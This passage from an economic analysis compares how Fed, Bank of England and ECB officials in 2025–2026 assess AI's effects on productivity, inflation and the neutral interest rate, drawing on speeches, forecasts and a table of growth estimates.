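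Governor Christopher Waller, who shared the panel with Goolsbee in May, doubted that people spend much of their future income in advance. He suggested adding to the model consumers who dislike sudden changes in their spending, and others who live from one payday to the next and can't borrow. The economists added both, with about a third of households in the second group, and the policy rate still rose. It rose even with 99% of households in that group, because the few who can save determine r* in this model. That result may reflect the model more than how American households behave, and it doesn't settle how large the effect is in practice.

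Expectations in 2026 look more like those of 1999. The economists cite a survey in which the typical economist, technology worker and member of the public all expected AI to raise productivity growth significantly within ten years. Share prices also suggest high expectations. According to Reuters, Goolsbee told a Bank of Japan conference in late May that more hype about future productivity might require higher rates, and that an oil shock or broken supply chains would make the problem worse.

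### Warsh as chair

Warsh took office in May 2026 and soon set up five task forces, including one on productivity and jobs. According to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), the leaders of that task force are Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. Their job is to study how fast and how far technologies such as AI are spreading, and what that implies for the Fed's goals on inflation and employment.

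By late August, Warsh (2026) was treating AI's potential as separate from current interest-rate decisions. In his speech *In Our Time*, at the Fed's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, he said that the potential for much higher growth was increasing, but he left open whether and when AI would cause a lasting rise in productivity. He also said the task forces' recommendations would "have no bearing" on current decisions.

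His concern at Jackson Hole was inflation. Prices had risen 3.7% over twelve months, and at an annual rate of 4.1% over the latest six. He checked whether a few items were distorting the total and found that 54% of its 199 components had risen by more than 3% in a year, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. Unemployment was 4.1%, which he considered full employment. Business investment in equipment and intangibles was up about 9%, and he attributed more than half of this year's growth in capital spending to AI. He said he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive, and that the Fed had "work to do" unless it could be confident that underlying inflation was heading to target fast enough.

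He also remarked that wage growth had long been an unreliable guide to future inflation. That is in some tension with his earlier case for cuts, because if wage growth is of little use in predicting inflation, a fall in wage costs per unit of output may not be much use either.

Warsh promised no decision in that speech, but in September the FOMC raised the policy rate to a range of 3.75–4%. After subtracting the 3.7% inflation he had cited, this still left the real policy rate barely above zero. The real rate was more than 3% in Greenspan's day, and the committee's March projections implied a real neutral rate of 1.1%. Using expected inflation would give a higher real rate, since Warsh said medium-term expectations looked stable. The committee left the policy rate unchanged in October.

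That month Goolsbee warned in an interview of "spillover" from AI-related price spikes into unrelated parts of the economy (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026, *AI is an inflation problem, Fed's Goolsbee says*). In November, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (CBS News, 2026) reported that he blamed data centre construction and other AI investment for part of the inflation. New figures showed that inflation had sped up in October, with smartphone prices rising at their fastest pace on record as AI companies competed for chips.

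Warsh didn't mention inflation when he opened the task force's conference in San Francisco on 16 November. According to Rugaber, he was still hopeful about growth but spent more time on the risks than in earlier speeches. One risk was that AI might put many people out of work. Another was that the returns on the investment might disappoint, in which case share prices could fall, the economy slow and unemployment rise. The second would be a reason to cut rates, but almost the opposite of the one he first gave. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, when firms prepare for a technological advance that never comes, output drops and inflation falls below target.

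Andreessen was more doubtful about productivity than one might expect of a technology investor. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying that both "utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed". He argued that regulation and weak competition keep health care, education and housing from changing quickly, so AI may do little for economy-wide productivity growth. Other speakers were more hopeful. The head of a large hospital group said that AI note-taking saved some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day, although health care is one of the industries Andreessen expected to change slowly.

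In early December the policy rate was still 3.75–4%, and many of Warsh's colleagues had signalled support for further increases, possibly at that month's meeting. He had asked the task forces to report by the end of the year but warned that some might be late.

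## What the Bank of England and the European Central Bank have said

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, and Christine Lagarde, president of the ECB, are roughly as hopeful about AI as most Fed officials. Neither has made Warsh's argument that a coming productivity boom justifies lower interest rates. They worry more about whether and when their economies will get the gains.

### Bailey and the next general-purpose technology

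In a lecture at Leicester University in March 2025, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey compared AI to electricity and said it "could over time lift growth rates", Milliken of Reuters reported. He thinks AI is the most likely candidate for a new general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most industries and leads to further inventions.

In *Can AI make cutlery?*, a speech at a dinner of Sheffield's cutlery trade in May 2026, Bailey (2026) put the UK's potential growth at 2.8% a year from 1990 to 2006 and 1.3% in the 15 or so years since the financial crisis. Productivity's contribution fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.4, which more than accounts for the drop. Bailey thinks part of the cause is that the internet, now in use everywhere, adds less to growth each year, and the next technology has yet to replace it as a source of growth.

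Bailey said steam power took eight decades from James Watt's first engine to make a major contribution to growth, and electricity took four from Thomas Edison's first power station in 1882. Daly's figure for electricity was nearly 100 years because she started with Faraday, so the lag depends heavily on the starting point. Bailey thought AI was developing much faster than earlier technologies, with a new model every three or four months. But he expected the biggest gains to come from wholly new products, which need further inventions, rather than from automating existing tasks.

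He found no clear answer on jobs in history either. Real wages in Britain stagnated from the 1780s to the 1840s even though productivity growth had risen. Factory electrification, however, raised wages fairly quickly and narrowed inequality. In an interview reported in eWeek's *Bank of England Governor Reckons AI Unlikely to Cause 'Mass Unemployment'*, he called AI's potential to improve productivity growth "pretty substantial", but warned that young people might lose the junior jobs in which they learn a profession.

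Bailey also thinks AI can succeed while its investors lose money. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey* (2025) reports that he said in November 2025 that a large productivity boost was likely and that markets could still be in a bubble. Both could be true because competition may pass the gains to customers and leave little profit for the companies whose shares have soared. "Everybody is currently priced to be a winner," he said in City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI*. By autumn 2026 the worry extended to borrowing. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported that the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued that year.

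In Zurich on 9 November 2026, Andrew Bailey repeated that investors might be paying for gains that come late or never. He also said that AI investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026).

### The Bank of England's forecast

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* estimates that AI has added about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth since early 2024. The figure comes from a survey in which firms said that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years. Output per worker has lately grown about 1.5% a year, so AI would account for roughly a tenth of that growth.

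Bank staff attribute most of the recent strength in productivity growth to causes other than AI. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2022 and 2023, when hiring was difficult, and have since let staff numbers fall gradually while output grew. Higher minimum wages and payroll taxes also led firms to cut low-paid jobs, which raises average output per worker. Productivity growth picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, where AI matters less. It also picked up in information and communication, where AI matters more, but did not exceed its pre-pandemic average.

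The same firms expect AI to add about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, more than five times what they report for the last three. They expect roughly half of this to come from faster output growth and half from slower employment growth. If the people they don't hire find no other work, unemployment will rise and potential output will grow faster than actual output, which would tend to lower inflation.

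The Monetary Policy Committee's forecast has no separate figure for AI. The committee assumes trend productivity growth of 1% a year and treats a bigger gain as an upside risk. It forecasts growth in output per worker of only 0.8% in both 2028 and 2029.

Leaving the trend estimate at 1% seems more reasonable given Williams's point about noisy data. If the committee closed a tenth of the gap between its estimate and actual growth each year, two years of 1.5% growth would raise the estimate only to about 1.1%. Estimates of past growth are also still changing. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics announced a new method that puts growth in output per hour at close to 1% a year from 2009 to 2024, about twice the earlier estimate. The slowdown Bailey described in May was therefore milder than his figures suggested, though growth was still well below its rate before the slowdown.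 The revision did not change GDP. Statisticians had overestimated hours worked, partly because people on holiday are less likely to answer the survey. The revision therefore provides little information about how much spare capacity the economy had.

For now, the Bank sees AI in Britain mainly as a source of demand. Its staff attribute just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026 to new AI-related activity, mostly in developing and installing the technology. The estimate is approximate because it is based on all software, consulting and data services, adjusted for the long-run trend. AI is also raising import prices, because demand for memory chips has pushed up export prices in China and other Asian economies.

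Neither effect is the main reason British interest rates have risen. The committee voted 8–1 in November to raise its policy rate from 3.75% to 4%, and the dissenter wanted 4.25%. Inflation was 3.5%, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by mid-2027, mostly because conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices.

British rate-setters link productivity to labour costs, but their concern has been too little productivity growth. Some members of the Monetary Policy Committee warned that weak productivity growth could add to unit labour costs, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026). Jonathan Haskel, who left the committee in August 2024, rejected the argument that AI justifies rate cuts in an interview with MNI, *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*. He now expects faster adoption than he did at the Bank, and thought it right to include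 some gain from AI in forecasts. But he said the gain firms then expected, 0.6 points a year, was "really a lot". Their expected gain later rose to 0.9 points.

### Estimates for the euro area

Lagarde's statements became somewhat more positive over a year. Opening an ECB conference on AI on 1 April 2025, she welcomed the possible productivity gains but expected inequality among workers to increase, according to American Banker's *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe*. In *The transformative power of AI* that November, she called AI's effect on the whole economy "still barely visible in the data" (Lagarde, 2025). In February 2026 she told a European Parliament committee that AI was "increasing productivity" and had not yet caused waves of redundancies, according to Reuters' *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says* (2026).

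In *AI and the euro area economy*, a March speech, the ECB's chief economist Philip Lane (2026) cited a study which found that adopting AI made EU firms 4% more productive without reducing employment. He still described the effects on the euro area as a whole as limited and uncertain. His speech is probably a better guide to firms than to the national accounts.

He compared the ECB staff's estimates with those from Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, the OECD and the economists Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Simon Bunel and Antonin Bergaud.

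| Whose estimate | What it covers | Addition to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| ECB staff | Euro area, ten years | 0.2 to 0.4 points of TFP |
| Bergaud (2024) | Euro area | 0.29 points of productivity |
| Acemoglu (2025) | Ten years | Less than 0.07 points of TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Median of their estimates | 0.68 points of TFP |
| OECD (2025) | Ten years, in countries such as the US and UK with high exposure and wide adoption | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity |
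| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Ten years, widespread adoption | About 1.5 points of labour productivity |
| McKinsey (2023) | To 2040, including other automation | Up to 3.4 points of productivity |

TFP and labour productivity figures are not directly comparable. If each point of TFP corresponds to 1.5 points of labour productivity, as before, the ECB staff's range becomes about 0.3 to 0.6 points of labour productivity, still well below what Goldman Sachs and McKinsey expected. The top of the TFP range that Barr cited is also more than twice the top of the ECB staff's TFP range.

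The ECB staff assumed that AI makes the tasks it can help with 40% more productive, and that 40% to 50% of GDP is exposed to it, or up to 60% in some versions. Most of the difference between their results comes from the speed of adoption. In the slow case, 40% of employees use AI after ten years, as with earlier general-purpose technologies, and total factor productivity grows about 0.2 percentage points a year faster. In the fast case, adoption reaches 40% in three years and then rises more gradually, which adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year.

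The ECB's consumer survey found that 26% of employees used AI at work in 2024 and 40% in 2025, so by that measure the slow case is already out of date. But the survey counts a worker who occasionally asks a chatbot for help the same as one whose whole job has changed. In another ECB survey, two-thirds of the 5,000 firms said their employees used AI, but only 7% of firms used it significantly. If productivity depends on firms reorganising their work, as Daly argued, the share of employees using AI overstates Europe's progress.

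### What holds Europe back

Lane listed several obstacles. Europe has many small firms, which adopt AI less often than large ones. Rules on AI can add cost and uncertainty for firms that move early, and in some countries workers are slow to move between jobs. Firms that use little or no AI mention ethical concerns, incompatible systems and a lack of skills. A data-centre trade group also warned of a lack of electricity.

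Finance is a problem because banks dominate lending in the euro area. A bank that lends to a factory can seize the machines if the loan goes bad, but an AI start-up may own little besides software and ideas. Start-ups therefore need venture capital, which is much scarcer in Europe than in the United States. Between 2008 and 2021, close to 30% of start-ups founded in Europe that became worth more than $1 billion moved abroad, mostly to America.

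In August 2026 Lagarde said that a fragmented single market could not support Europe's ambition to compete in AI, according to *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (Vasques and Bertuzzi, 2026). A start-up that faces different national rules finds it harder to spread its development costs over customers across Europe.

A central bank can't remove these obstacles by changing interest rates, so European officials address most of their recommendations to governments. Lagarde wants fewer barriers between national markets. Lane wants deeper, more integrated capital markets and a faster move to renewable energy. He and Bailey also favour investment in skills. On rates, Lane recommended only a "data-dependent approach", which commits the ECB to neither cuts nor increases.

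Isabel Schnabel, another member of the ECB's Executive Board, has been wary of asking central banks to promote growth. She spoke about the euro area's technology gap in February 2024. In a New York speech two years later, Schnabel (2026) recalled that many central banks kept policy loose to support growth in the 1960s and 1970s, and that inflation then rose sharply. Her warning also applies to the idea that loose monetary policy would help AI spread.

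### The neutral rate in Europe

Lane accepted the usual argument that optimism about AI raises r*. But he thought households would probably learn about their future incomes slowly, citing research Williams co-wrote. Workers unsure whether AI will replace them may also save more as a precaution. Slow learning and extra saving would both limit the early rise in demand and r*.

Like Musalem, he linked r* to how long faster productivity growth lasts. He thought the faster growth could last if AI speeds up innovation, but not if AI only spreads through the economy and matures.

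Lane argues that AI could raise European productivity and still lower the European neutral rate, r*. If a German manufacturer pays an American company to use its AI, the manufacturer becomes more productive, but the data centre and much of the investment behind it may be in Texas. If European savers also put their money into American technology companies, investment in Europe could fall while incomes rise. Lower demand for investment funds in Europe would push r* down.

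Parts of Lane's scenario have already begun. Euro area payments to owners of US intellectual property increased fivefold in a decade, and about a third of euro area residents' holdings of listed shares are in US markets. But those payments cover far more than AI, and Lane presented it as one possible scenario among several.

The ECB's estimates of the neutral policy rate have hardly changed since 2024. In March they ranged from 1.75% to 2.5%, and only the top of the range had risen, by a quarter of a percentage point. Lane attributed that rise to higher long-term market rates, which partly reflected expected government borrowing and the ECB's smaller presence in the bond market. Subtracting 2% inflation gives an r* between −0.25% and 0.5%, compared with 1.1% in the Fed's projections. When the ECB raised its policy rate to 2.5% in September 2026, the rate only reached the top of the ECB's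 neutral range.

The Bank of England has said less on this subject. Its November report briefly discusses r* but does not connect it with AI, and Bailey's Sheffield speech does not mention interest rates.

### More cautious, or a different economy?

Bailey, Lagarde and Warsh shared a panel at the ECB's annual forum in Portugal on 1 July 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody there could say with confidence whether AI would make a central banker's job easier or harder. The three differ little on AI's eventual promise.

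Digital investment made up 27% of all investment in the United States in 2025 and 13% in the euro area, according to Lane. Seven technology companies account for about 40% of the value of the S&P 500, while Europe's two big AI-related firms, ASML and SAP, make up about 4% of the main European index. An AI boom therefore raises spending less in Europe, both through construction and by making shareholders feel richer. So European officials have less reason than Cook or Musalem to fear inflation from AI investment at home, although Europe still imports some inflation through chip prices.

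The gap in everyday use is smaller. Jefferson's figure for American workers in mid-2025 was 46%, not far above the ECB's 40%. Surveys of firms are harder to compare. Two-thirds of firms used AI in the ECB's survey and 17% in the US Census Bureau's, probably because the ECB counted any use by employees. The effect on productivity so far may also be similar, since the Bank of England says British firms' estimate of 0.5% over three years is in line with reports from other countries.

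European officials therefore have weaker evidence of an AI investment boom than the Fed does, but not clearly weaker evidence of productivity gains. Caution explains some of the remaining difference between them. A European official who wanted lower rates could combine Warsh's argument about costs with Lane's scenario, in which Europe imports AI and the neutral rate falls. That case would avoid the main American objection, that a productivity boom raises the neutral rate. Lane himself, however, concluded that AI's net effect on the neutral rate was uncertain.
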